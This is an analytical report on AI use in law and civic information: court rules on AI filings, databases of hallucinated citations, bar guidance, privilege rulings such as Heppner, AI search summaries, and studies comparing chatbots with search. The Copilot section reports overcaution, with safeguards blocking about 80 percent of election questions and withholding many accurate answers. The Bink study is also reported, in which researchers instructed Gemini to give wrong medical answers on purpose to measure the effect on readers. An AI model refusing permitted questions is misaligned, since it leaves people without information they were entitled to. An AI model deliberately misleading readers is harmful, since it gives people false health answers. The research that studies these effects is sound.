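Courts can set their own rules on AI, so California tells litigants to check whether it is allowed. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) quotes a rule that would require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy.

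Courts have good reasons to want such rules. Judges and opposing parties have to look up every citation, and an invented one wastes their time. The opponent may be another person of modest means who pays a lawyer by the hour. AI also makes it easy to write at length. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in mid-2025 generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, so total entries per court rose 158 percent, while the number of judges hardly changes. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, told one litigant that a court could not be expected to sift through hundreds of pages dumped on it.

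These reasons support limits on length and a duty to check citations better than they support a ban on AI. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also generated more entries, 22.5 compared with 18.2, so self-represented people are not the only cause of the extra work. Judges cannot reliably tell who used AI, so a ban would mostly restrain honest people. It would also deprive litigants of the benefits that California lists, such as help with grammar, which matter most to people like Zhong, who speaks English as a second language. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has noticed better-drafted pleadings as well as invented cases, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*.

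A certificate is milder because it allows AI use and requires a check. But a litigant who believes the chatbot's answers can sign it sincerely. The certificate would work better if the form specified what checking means, for example by having the litigant confirm that they had used a court's website or a free database to open every case they cite.

### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was only alleged.

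The database held about 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

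The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, so if he dates cases by when they were decided, 944 are from earlier years. That is about 230 more than the database held in December 2025, so he apparently found many of the older cases late and may find more from recent months. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, is less optimistic. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he writes that he knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem, but by October 2026 he had 100 entries, some of them only suspected.

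Self-represented people account for most of the known cases. Hicks reports that they are the majority in Charlotin's database. They make up 64 percent of entries in Lee's collection, although he also counts lawyers who represented themselves and companies without lawyers as self-represented. Law360 Canada reported that fictitious cases came from self-represented litigants in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions, or 78 percent.

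These percentages do not show that self-represented people make more mistakes with AI than lawyers do. Comparing their error rates would require knowing how many documents each group prepared with AI, including the accurate ones, and courts do not record this. A judge has no reason to write a decision about a chatbot-drafted motion whose citations are all real.

According to Vaquill, the database contained 1,492 American cases in October 2026. Self-represented litigants filed about 100,000 federal civil cases in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Even if all 1,492 came from those federal cases, courts would have caught invented material in only about 1.5 percent of them. The true detected share must be lower, because the 1,492 also include filings by lawyers, cases in state courts and cases filed in 2026. The rate of undetected errors is unknown and may be much higher.

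### Sanctions on people without lawyers

Courts have responded differently to self-represented litigants who file false citations. According to Charlotin's database, an Alberta court disregarded a litigant's fabricated citations in July 2025 but did not order the litigant to pay costs. The AI Incident Database lists an Arizona probate case in which the court reportedly sanctioned a self-represented appellant over false citations.

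A Wisconsin appeal from August 2024 shows why judges sometimes lose patience with people who represent themselves. A credit union pointed out that the cases in its opponent's brief did not exist and suggested that she had used AI. In her reply, she did not respond to the accusation but cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find. Charlotin records that the court strongly admonished her and told her that people without lawyers must follow the same rules as attorneys, but did not fine her.

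Marz argues that courts should educate and correct litigants rather than punish them, since most are doing their best. That is fair for a first mistake, because many people do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and a large penalty could frighten others away from court. Leniency is harder to defend for someone who has already been warned. The opponent still had to pay somebody to look for the invented cases, and a modest order to cover that cost would be easier to justify than dismissing a claim that may be sound.

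## Bar associations and their two kinds of advice

A self-represented litigant who cites invented cases risks a rebuke or an order for costs, and a lawyer who does so can also face disciplinary proceedings. The bodies that represent and regulate lawyers still let them use chatbots under certain conditions, but when legal bodies address the public, they mostly recommend asking a lawyer instead.

### The Ayinde judgment

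Much of the current British guidance followed a High Court judgment of June 2025, usually called *Ayinde*, which dealt with two unrelated cases. In one, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had produced a witness statement with 18 fictional cases. According to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* (2025), the barrister admitted that her citations might have come from AI summaries on a search page, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. Looking up every case before citing it would have prevented both mistakes, which a rule against using ChatGPT probably would not have done.

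The High Court judges in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) wrote that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research", a passage quoted in Children in the Middle's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Case Law*. That statement will date quickly because it describes the products of early 2025, but the court's instructions to the profession should last longer. Dame Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, told heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that courts would ask in future whether the profession's leaders had done so.

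The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, first published advice on chatbots in January 2024. It updated that advice in November 2025, and its chair, Barbara Mills, cited the High Court judgment when she launched the new version, according to the Bar Council's *Updated guidance on generative AI for the Bar*. The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers, gave *Ayinde* as one of its reasons for issuing its own guidance in May 2026.

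### What lawyers have to do

In its updated *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), the Bar Council finds "nothing inherently improper" in using reliable AI tools for legal work. Barristers must understand the tool, check that every case it cites exists and supports the argument, and keep confidential material out of it unless they know how it handles what they type. They have the same responsibility when using specialised legal products. The Bar Council supports this last point with a Stanford study in which such products hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, but the study dates from May 2024 and is weak evidence about today's tools.

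The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) asks barristers to judge the risk of each use by considering three factors together. The table gives some of the guidance's examples.

| | Likely low risk | Likely medium risk | Likely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the output goes | Meeting reminders | Preliminary research | Court submissions, work with vulnerable clients |
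| What the barrister uses the tool for | Spelling and grammar | Legal research | Drafting, automated actions |
| Which tool | Spelling tool with data protection | Legal AI product, or a general one in a secure environment | General chatbot without adequate data protection, AI agents |

Alaska's court system gave up on a similar scheme for litigants because the risk depended so much on context. The Bar Standards Board can let barristers judge the context, since they are trained to do so and are accountable for their mistakes.

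The regulator is much stricter about free, general-purpose chatbots. It considers them usually too risky for any legal work or client-specific task, because their terms typically let the provider store what users type and train models on it. In effect, it advises barristers not to use these chatbots for work. For other tools, barristers must follow the rules on outsourcing, so the contract with the provider has to protect the client's data and the barrister remains responsible for the work. They must also tell the client if AI materially changes the service. Even barristers who never use AI need to understand it, since their clients and opponents may use it.

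American bodies impose similar duties. The *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026), from the State Bar of California's professional conduct committee, tells lawyers to verify any AI-assisted work independently before relying on it and warns that not knowing about hallucinations is no excuse. It also says that lawyers who manage others need policies, training and oversight to protect confidentiality and keep AI from replacing legal analysis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, also covers checking and supervision, and requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar* (2026) calls recent guidance from both associations flawed, although the Mississippi opinion likewise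 permits AI provided lawyers protect client confidences.

### What the public hears

The Queensland Law Society's *QLS campaign warns against rise of AI-generated “legal advice”* announced a campaign with the slogan "For real legal advice, ask a solicitor". The society had noticed more people preparing their own legal documents with AI, often without understanding the tools' limits. It accepts AI for general information, so it advises against using AI only for legal advice. But people don't always know which of the two they are asking for. Someone who asks how much notice a landlord must give wants general information, yet may use the answer to decide whether to move out.

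In April 2026 the Flemish Bar warned the Belgian public about a legal chatbot, AILawyer.be. The Law Society of Ireland's *Flemish Bar’s AI reliability warning* reported that the Bar urged people never to enter confidential data into such services. The developers replied that they meant the site for preliminary information and that they inform users through disclaimers that it is not a lawyer. Richard Atkinson, while president of the Law Society of England and Wales, gave his public warning a milder title, *Think twice before you take legal advice from AI*.

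Individual lawyers also issue warnings, which readers can mistake for official ones. *Aussies risk serious consequences by relying on AI for legal advice* (Robbie, 2026) reports the views of Avinash Singh, the principal lawyer at one Australian firm. His concerns may be sound, but they are one lawyer's opinion rather than official advice.

Barristers are told they may use chatbots under certain conditions, even though they have an excellent substitute. Sharp pointed out that they can always use the libraries of the Inns of Court, their professional societies. Members of the public have much worse substitutes, yet the advice they get is closer to not using chatbots at all. The best defence of this difference is that a barrister can recognise a bad legal argument and most clients can't, which is a good reason to give the public more cautious advice.

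### Privilege and the Heppner case

Lawyers have another reason to warn clients about chatbots: legal privilege, which lets people tell their lawyer the truth without creating evidence for the other side. In American federal courts, attorney-client privilege protects a communication between a client and a lawyer if they intended it to be confidential, kept it confidential, and made it to obtain or give legal advice. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

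Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had lawyers, but after learning that he was the target of an investigation, he also used Claude to produce reports on his possible defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that he had prepared the documents to talk to counsel, had included information from counsel, and had later shared the results with counsel.

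Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in February 2026. In his opinion, *United States v. Heppner*, he held that the documents were not communications with a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. He also held that they were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy at the time that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but decided against him because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent.

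Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Any privileged information Heppner had typed into Claude lost its protection, just as if he had told another outsider. Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, because Heppner's lawyers had not prepared or requested them and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, since a sound analysis of the weaknesses in someone's defence is more useful to a prosecutor than a muddled one. Stricter privacy terms would weaken the argument about confidentiality, but the chatbot still wouldn't be a lawyer.

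British authorities give similar warnings. An immigration tribunal wrote in 2026 that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" puts them in the public domain and waives privilege. This description is technically wrong, because ChatGPT is not open source and conversations do not normally appear on the public internet, but lawyers still have to take the ruling seriously. The Solicitors Regulation Authority repeated the concern in a warning notice that August, as Today's Family Lawyer reported.

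### Rulings that protect the chats

*AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Venable, says that some commentators overstate *Heppner* when they conclude that any use of AI in a legal matter gives up privilege. Four other American courts protected litigants' chats in the same year.

| Case (2026) | Who used the chatbot | Had a lawyer? | Chats protected? |
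|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, February | Criminal defendant | Yes | No |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February | Civil plaintiff | No | Yes |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March | Civil litigant | No | Yes |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | Civil plaintiff | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | Civil defendant | No | Yes |

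All four courts relied on work product protection, which is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. The *Warner* court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* explains that the judge treated the plaintiff's chats as a record of her own thinking. The *Morgan* court added that people without lawyers are both party and advocate, so their papers should get the same protection as an advocate's. Gregg and Clinton (2026), in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, see this as the main difference from Heppner, who had lawyers but acted without them.

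*Tate* is harder to reconcile with Rakoff's reasoning, because the plaintiff did have a lawyer. The law firm Jones Walker calls it the first decision to protect the chats of a represented party in an ordinary commercial case. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and the judge found that this plainly included the plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as an express rejection of *Heppner*. But the judge made the plaintiff disclose which documents obtained in the lawsuit it had shared with ChatGPT.

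A litigant can also break a confidentiality order by giving documents it covers to an AI tool. In December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman, who was representing himself against Airbnb, had done this by letting OpenAI's agent Codex read a folder of the company's confidential files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tillman said he had never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. The court counted Codex's access as submission, and Tillman had not first certified the safeguards the order required.

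The privilege warning is therefore most useful to people who face criminal charges and already have a lawyer, because they have a great deal to lose and can ask the lawyer before they type anything. The warning is a weaker reason for a tenant without a lawyer to avoid chatbots in an eviction case, since the courts in *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* protected people in roughly that position. Other courts need not follow these trial-court rulings, though, so even the tenant would be wise not to type admissions into a chatbot.

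### Licences and self-interest

Lawyers lose work when people ask a chatbot instead, so they have a commercial interest in warning the public. Some of the warnings read like advertising. *The Dangers of Using AI for Legal Advice*, from Legal Examiner, a legal marketing site, claims that people who use chatbots for legal purposes are essentially waiving their right to privacy, then recommends contacting a lawyer and mentions free consultations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* suggests that lawyers advise clients not to rely on AI for legal advice "without consulting your firm". The Queensland slogan also directs people to the society's own members.

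But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Rakoff had no fees at stake. In *A new safe and free legal AI tool for everyone*, Atkinson argued for a public tool to help with problems such as divorce, housing and employment, and cited an estimate that it could save the justice system about £72 million over five years. Such a tool would presumably take some work from solicitors. Chatbot users also may not be the clients solicitors stand to lose. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* reported that one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for it, and that these users were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity.

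The profession has an interest in this advice, but it can still be right. Its strongest argument is that a licence comes with duties and remedies. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and a client who gets bad advice can complain to a regulator or sue for negligence. Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to “circumvent lawyers”* quotes a professional society's warning that unregulated companies offering legal chatbots guarantee neither confidentiality nor protection from conflicts. Rakoff similarly wrote that privilege depends on a trusting relationship with someone "who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". These advantages are real, and a more accurate chatbot would still lack them. But someone who can't afford a lawyer doesn't gain them by giving up ChatGPT.

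Rules against the unauthorised practice of law go further than warnings and forbid people without a licence to do a lawyer's work. It has never been clear where that work begins. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, an American court in 1967 convicted a non-lawyer for publishing a best-selling book of advice on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on free speech grounds. A chatbot is harder to defend because, while a book gives every reader the same text, a chatbot applies the law to the facts a user types in, which is much of what a lawyer does.

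The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, after defeating two frivolous lawsuits by a person who relied on ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, 2026). Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, but OpenAI denies it, and its terms restrict tailored legal advice without a licensed professional (Brown, *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, 2026). Licensing is supposed to protect the person who receives the advice, but this complaint comes from that person's opponent in court. If Nippon wins, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from giving such advice to anyone, including people who have no other help.

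## AI answers at the top of search pages

The pupil barrister's invented citations in *Ayinde* may have come from AI summaries on a search page, without her opening a chatbot. People who follow advice to search instead of asking a chatbot can end up relying on AI in the same way. States United makes this point about voters, who meet Google's AI "without choosing to open a chatbot at all".

A warning against chatbots achieves little if people just switch to another language model. In States United's tests from autumn 2025, ChatGPT's error rate was about one percentage point higher than Google's, so persuading 100 voters to read Google's AI summary instead of asking ChatGPT would have prevented about one wrong answer. The same switch would have prevented none in the tests from early 2026.

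### Who reads the summaries

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. More people, 60 percent, read AI summaries in search results at least occasionally, while 30 percent do not and 10 percent are unsure. Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* gives the age breakdown for summaries.

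| Age | Use chatbots | Read AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 38% |
| All adults | 49% | 60% |

Sixty percent of adults read AI summaries and 49 percent use chatbots, so at least 11 percent read summaries without using chatbots. That is more than a fifth of the adults who don't use chatbots. Among people aged 50 to 64, at least 17 percent read summaries without using chatbots. The real figures are probably higher, because these minimums assume that every chatbot user also reads summaries, and some will not.

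Some of these people avoid chatbots on purpose. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. A person who distrusts ChatGPT's accuracy may still get answers from a language model when they search Google.

People may not notice AI summaries in their search results. In a Pew Research Center survey, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65 percent of adults said they came across the summaries at least sometimes, but another 13 percent weren't sure how often they did. People who can't tell which part of a search page is AI-generated will find it hard to follow advice to avoid AI.

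### What readers do next

A summary would matter less if people used it to reach the official page, but they rarely click its links. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025 and published the results in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to search pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

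These figures don't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on the same kind of browsing data, makes no causal claim because nobody assigned the summaries at random. Google shows them more often for some searches than for others, and people may click less on those searches anyway. Pew also had to rerun each search in April to see whether a summary appeared, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

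A search can succeed without a click, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that raised click measures but lowered the estimated share of these successes. Another change had the opposite effect. Someone who wants the date of an election and reads the correct date has no reason to click. But they have not checked the date with an official source, which conditional advice asks them to do.

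Even without a summary, searching did not reliably lead people to an official page. Users clicked none of the results in 85 percent of visits to pages that had no summary. Many searched again or went to another site, so they may still have found the right page. Summaries seem to have strengthened an existing habit of not clicking on results.

How people phrase a search greatly affects whether Google shows an AI summary. In the Pew data, Google showed one for 18 percent of all searches, but for 60 percent of those that began with a word such as "who" or "when", 53 percent of those with ten or more words, and only 8 percent of those with one or two words. People tend to ask chatbots whole questions, so a person who types the same question into Google is especially likely to get an AI answer. The percentages are from early 2025 and may well have changed since.

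### How accurate the summaries are

The New York Times commissioned the best-known test of Google's summaries from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved between the rounds, with about 9 percent of answers wrong in the second. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

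Those last two figures describe correct answers, but some accounts misread them, including States United, which calls them error rates. If 91 percent of the February answers were correct and the links fully supported 44 percent of those, about 40 percent of all answers were correct and fully supported. Another 51 percent were correct without full support, which fits Oumi's statement that about half of the summaries contained unsupported facts. The standard is strict, since a linked page can confirm a summary's main point but lack some other detail in it.

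Readers who follow a link and find that the page doesn't confirm the answer cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or just badly sourced. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources. Facebook appeared with 5 percent of correct answers and 7 percent of incorrect ones, so a Facebook link is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

Google told the Times that the study has "serious holes". One limitation is that its benchmark questions are not a sample of what people search for. The Decoder multiplied the 9 percent error rate by Google's traffic to get millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that Google gets real searches wrong as often as benchmark questions. States United found no errors in Google's answers to ordinary voting questions in January and February, around the time of Oumi's second round of testing. The error rate evidently depends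 on the question, as it does for chatbots.

Google notes under each summary that AI responses may include mistakes. Some people still worry that the average person doesn't realise the answers need checking, according to beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, which reproduces part of the Times article.

### When the summary is wrong

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested what readers do with a wrong summary. The researchers gave each of 261 adults one of three yes-or-no medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. Participants could search freely and open pages before answering. They were randomly assigned to see links only, links with an AI summary above them, or both of these plus a chatbot to coach them in judging sources.

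Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, but the researchers had instructed it to give the wrong answer whenever a participant asked the medical question directly.

| Page | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 85.2% | 65.9% | 5.33 |
| Links and AI summary | 64.2% | 43.2% | 5.27 |
| Links, AI summary and coaching chatbot | 42.4% | 52.2% | 5.08 |

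The summary cut the odds of a correct answer by about three quarters, after adjusting for the topic and participants' familiarity with it. Participants who saw the summary were almost as confident as those who saw only links, so they mostly did not realise it had misled them.

Since the researchers made the summary wrong on purpose, the trial doesn't measure the effect of AI summaries in general. The wrong summary lowered the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points. If real summaries were wrong 9 percent of the time, as in Oumi's test, the wrong ones would lower the overall share by roughly 2 points (0.09 × 23). Correct summaries would make up for that if each raised the share by a little over 2 points. They had ample room to help, since a third of the people who saw only links answered incorrectly. Oumi's questions were not medical, and the true error rate for health questions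 could be higher. Still, the trial is compatible with summaries helping searchers on average while badly misleading the minority who get a wrong one.

Ordinary links also misled people, so someone who avoids AI completely can still come away believing in a treatment that doesn't work. Result snippets with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no", and 97 percent of participants' first clicks on either kind went to a "yes". The correct answer was yes only for melatonin, and 89 percent of participants across all three groups got that question right, compared with 42 percent for antioxidants and 33 percent for traction.

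People who used the coaching chatbot did not answer significantly better or worse than people with links alone. The chatbot did not give the answer but asked participants how they would judge a source. They spent about three minutes with it on average, mostly before searching, and then opened fewer results than anyone else. Some said it had made them think, but one complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results".

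### Chatbots compared with search

When researchers don't alter the chatbot's answers, its users often do about as well as people who search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports one such comparison from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the study, 1,147 UK residents researched two of four political topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Roughly half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with a set of statements, half true and half false.

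The chatbot users and the searchers both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, with nearly identical estimated gains. The chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for the searchers. In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version left people worse informed than the standard one.

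The trial is weaker evidence of equal benefit than its title suggests. On the statistical scale the researchers used, research improved beliefs by 0.26, and the two tools differed by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends well beyond the 0.05 difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The benefit from chatbots could have been about a third smaller than the benefit from search, or half again as large. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that chatbots left people misinformed while search engines informed them.

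The UK AI Security Institute concludes in its public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but it still advises people to check other sources. The institute's separate survey of 2,499 adults suggests that about 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election.

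Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research a long-running debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini or a search engine without AI. The researchers expected the chatbot users to do worse. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. The searchers added an average of 2.58 new arguments and the chatbot users 2.77, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also scored almost the same for the reasoning behind their own opinions, 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4.

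This study was big enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. Seventy percent of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa and most had university degrees, so they were an unusual group. The score for new arguments measured how many there were, not whether their claims were true. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from chatbots gained shallower knowledge than those who searched.

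### Who checks, and who rejects a right answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with web search, and every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could also use a search engine, as people can outside a laboratory, and a browser extension recorded which other pages they visited before choosing.

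Checking was a habit. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The accuracy of an answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Half of the participants were given a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, and they agreed with wrong answers more often than the other half did.

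Suspicion helped people when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The researchers asked participants how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Rating a question one standard deviation harder was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and nearly four-fifths lower odds when it was right. A warning that simply makes people distrust AI could therefore lead them to answer more questions incorrectly when the AI is right. This harm would be greater with a real product that is right nine times in ten than in an experiment where the chatbot was wrong half the time.

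But people gave the ratings after each answer. Someone who had already decided the chatbot was wrong may have called the question hard for that reason, so distrust may not have caused all the rejections.

Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy in this experiment, but visiting ordinary websites was not. This is weak evidence against checking an official site, because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A county's polling hours, by contrast, are usually on a single official page that settles the question.

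### Why the results differ

The AI answer in Bink and colleagues' study did harm because the researchers had made it wrong. The chatbots in the other two comparisons gave their normal answers, which were presumably right most of the time. The topics also matter, because one false sentence is enough to make a yes-or-no answer about back pain wrong, while a debate about school uniforms has no single right answer and most people already know some of the arguments.

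The models differed as well. Those in the British trial had no web search and would have struggled with recent events, but the questions did not depend much on them. In the Oxford trial of health advice, chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, partly because they left out symptoms, a problem that does not arise when people research immigration policy.

Participants in these experiments also had little reason to check. Bink and colleagues paid their participants £1 for about seven minutes, and over a third opened no results. Someone with real back pain might read more carefully. But Yazan and colleagues offered a ten-pence bonus for each question, and many participants still never left the page, so money alone may not get people to check. Ten pence is much less than a voter stands to lose from a wrong deadline, though.

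None of the four experiments tested the switch most people would make after a warning, from a current chatbot to a search page with its usual AI summary. The British and uniform-debate trials used search engines without AI, which is no longer how most people search. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study. The results are a better guide to how AI compares with older search engines than to the choice people have now.

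### Naming an address

People searching the web can still follow the advice "Do not use AI", but doing so takes more effort than it used to. They have to recognise the AI summary, skip it and choose among the links below. Google offers a "web" tab that shows results without a summary, but people have to know it exists. Yazan and colleagues first gave their participants a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries. In a pilot, people abandoned it for Google, so the researchers sent participants to Google's web tab instead. An institution that asks the public to change search engines can expect a similar response.

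A person who skips the AI summary and clicks on an ordinary result can still land on the kind of apparently AI-generated website that misled the chatbots in Schaul and Duncan's test.

An institution can avoid most of these problems by giving people the web address of the page they need. When New York's attorney general told voters to use official sources, voters who didn't know where to find those sources still had to search for them. A leaflet with the address of the page that lists the registration deadline makes that search unnecessary. People who type the site's name into Google anyway will know which result to look for, and they will often see no AI summary if short searches still produce as few of them as they did in 2025.

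The address also helps people who ignore the warning, because they can use it to check what a chatbot told them. They don't have to rely on the links in a summary, which may not support the answer even when it is correct. The advice doesn't require a definition of AI, and it stays valid when Google changes its search page. Early in 2026, for example, Google replaced some election summaries with lists of links.

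Giving people a web address works best when one office is responsible for the answer, as with a voting deadline. A national broadcaster in the United States can't give every voter the same address, since each state has its own site, but a county clerk can give one to all voters in the county. The Dutch regulator could name StemWijzer and Kieskompas because they were established tools for voting advice. A web page is less useful to a patient who doesn't know whether a headache is an emergency, so Egypt's health ministry was right to give a telephone number as well.

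## What companies changed in their products

Some companies now show an official web address to everyone who asks their chatbots how to vote. They have also blocked some questions and begun to answer others. It is often hard to tell whether an outside warning prompted a change, because companies seldom explain their decisions and may have planned the change before the warning.

### Copilot after a German test

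In 2024 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models on elections in three German states. It wrote 817 questions and collected nearly 600,000 answers. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September and Brandenburg on 22 September. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the group sent the companies its findings on the first two elections, then looked for changes around the third. Copilot had blocked about 35 percent of the questions in August and about 80 percent afterwards. The group saw no changes from Google or OpenAI.

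Microsoft had the findings and Copilot became stricter within weeks, which is good evidence that outside research changed a product. It isn't conclusive, because Microsoft was already restricting Copilot elsewhere and may have been extending that policy to Germany anyway. Microsoft spokesman Donny Turnbaugh said in July that the company was redirecting election questions to Bing search "out of an abundance of caution" (*A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*, 2024).

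The stricter safeguards also withheld many good answers. When Copilot replied, only about 5 to 10 percent of its answers contained a clear factual error, and 93 percent included links, mostly to reliable sources. If it would have answered the newly blocked questions equally well, then for every 100 questions asked, the safeguards prevented two to five wrong answers and withheld at least 40 without a clear error. Blocking also varied by topic, from about 80 percent of questions about the election process to as few as 2 percent on some topics about parties and candidates. AlgorithmWatch thought safeguards were particularly important for questions about candidates, because models sometimes invented scandals and other stories about them.

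Gemini's browser version blocked election questions very effectively, but the API that developers use did not. Through the API, 45 percent of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60 percent before the third.

### Safeguards from 2024

Google announced the Gemini restrictions in December 2023. The AI Democracy Projects did not test Gemini until January 2024, so their results cannot have caused the original decision. A Google spokesperson also said the restrictions followed the company's planned approach to elections, according to CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. Google later extended the restrictions to AI Overviews and several other products, explaining that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks".

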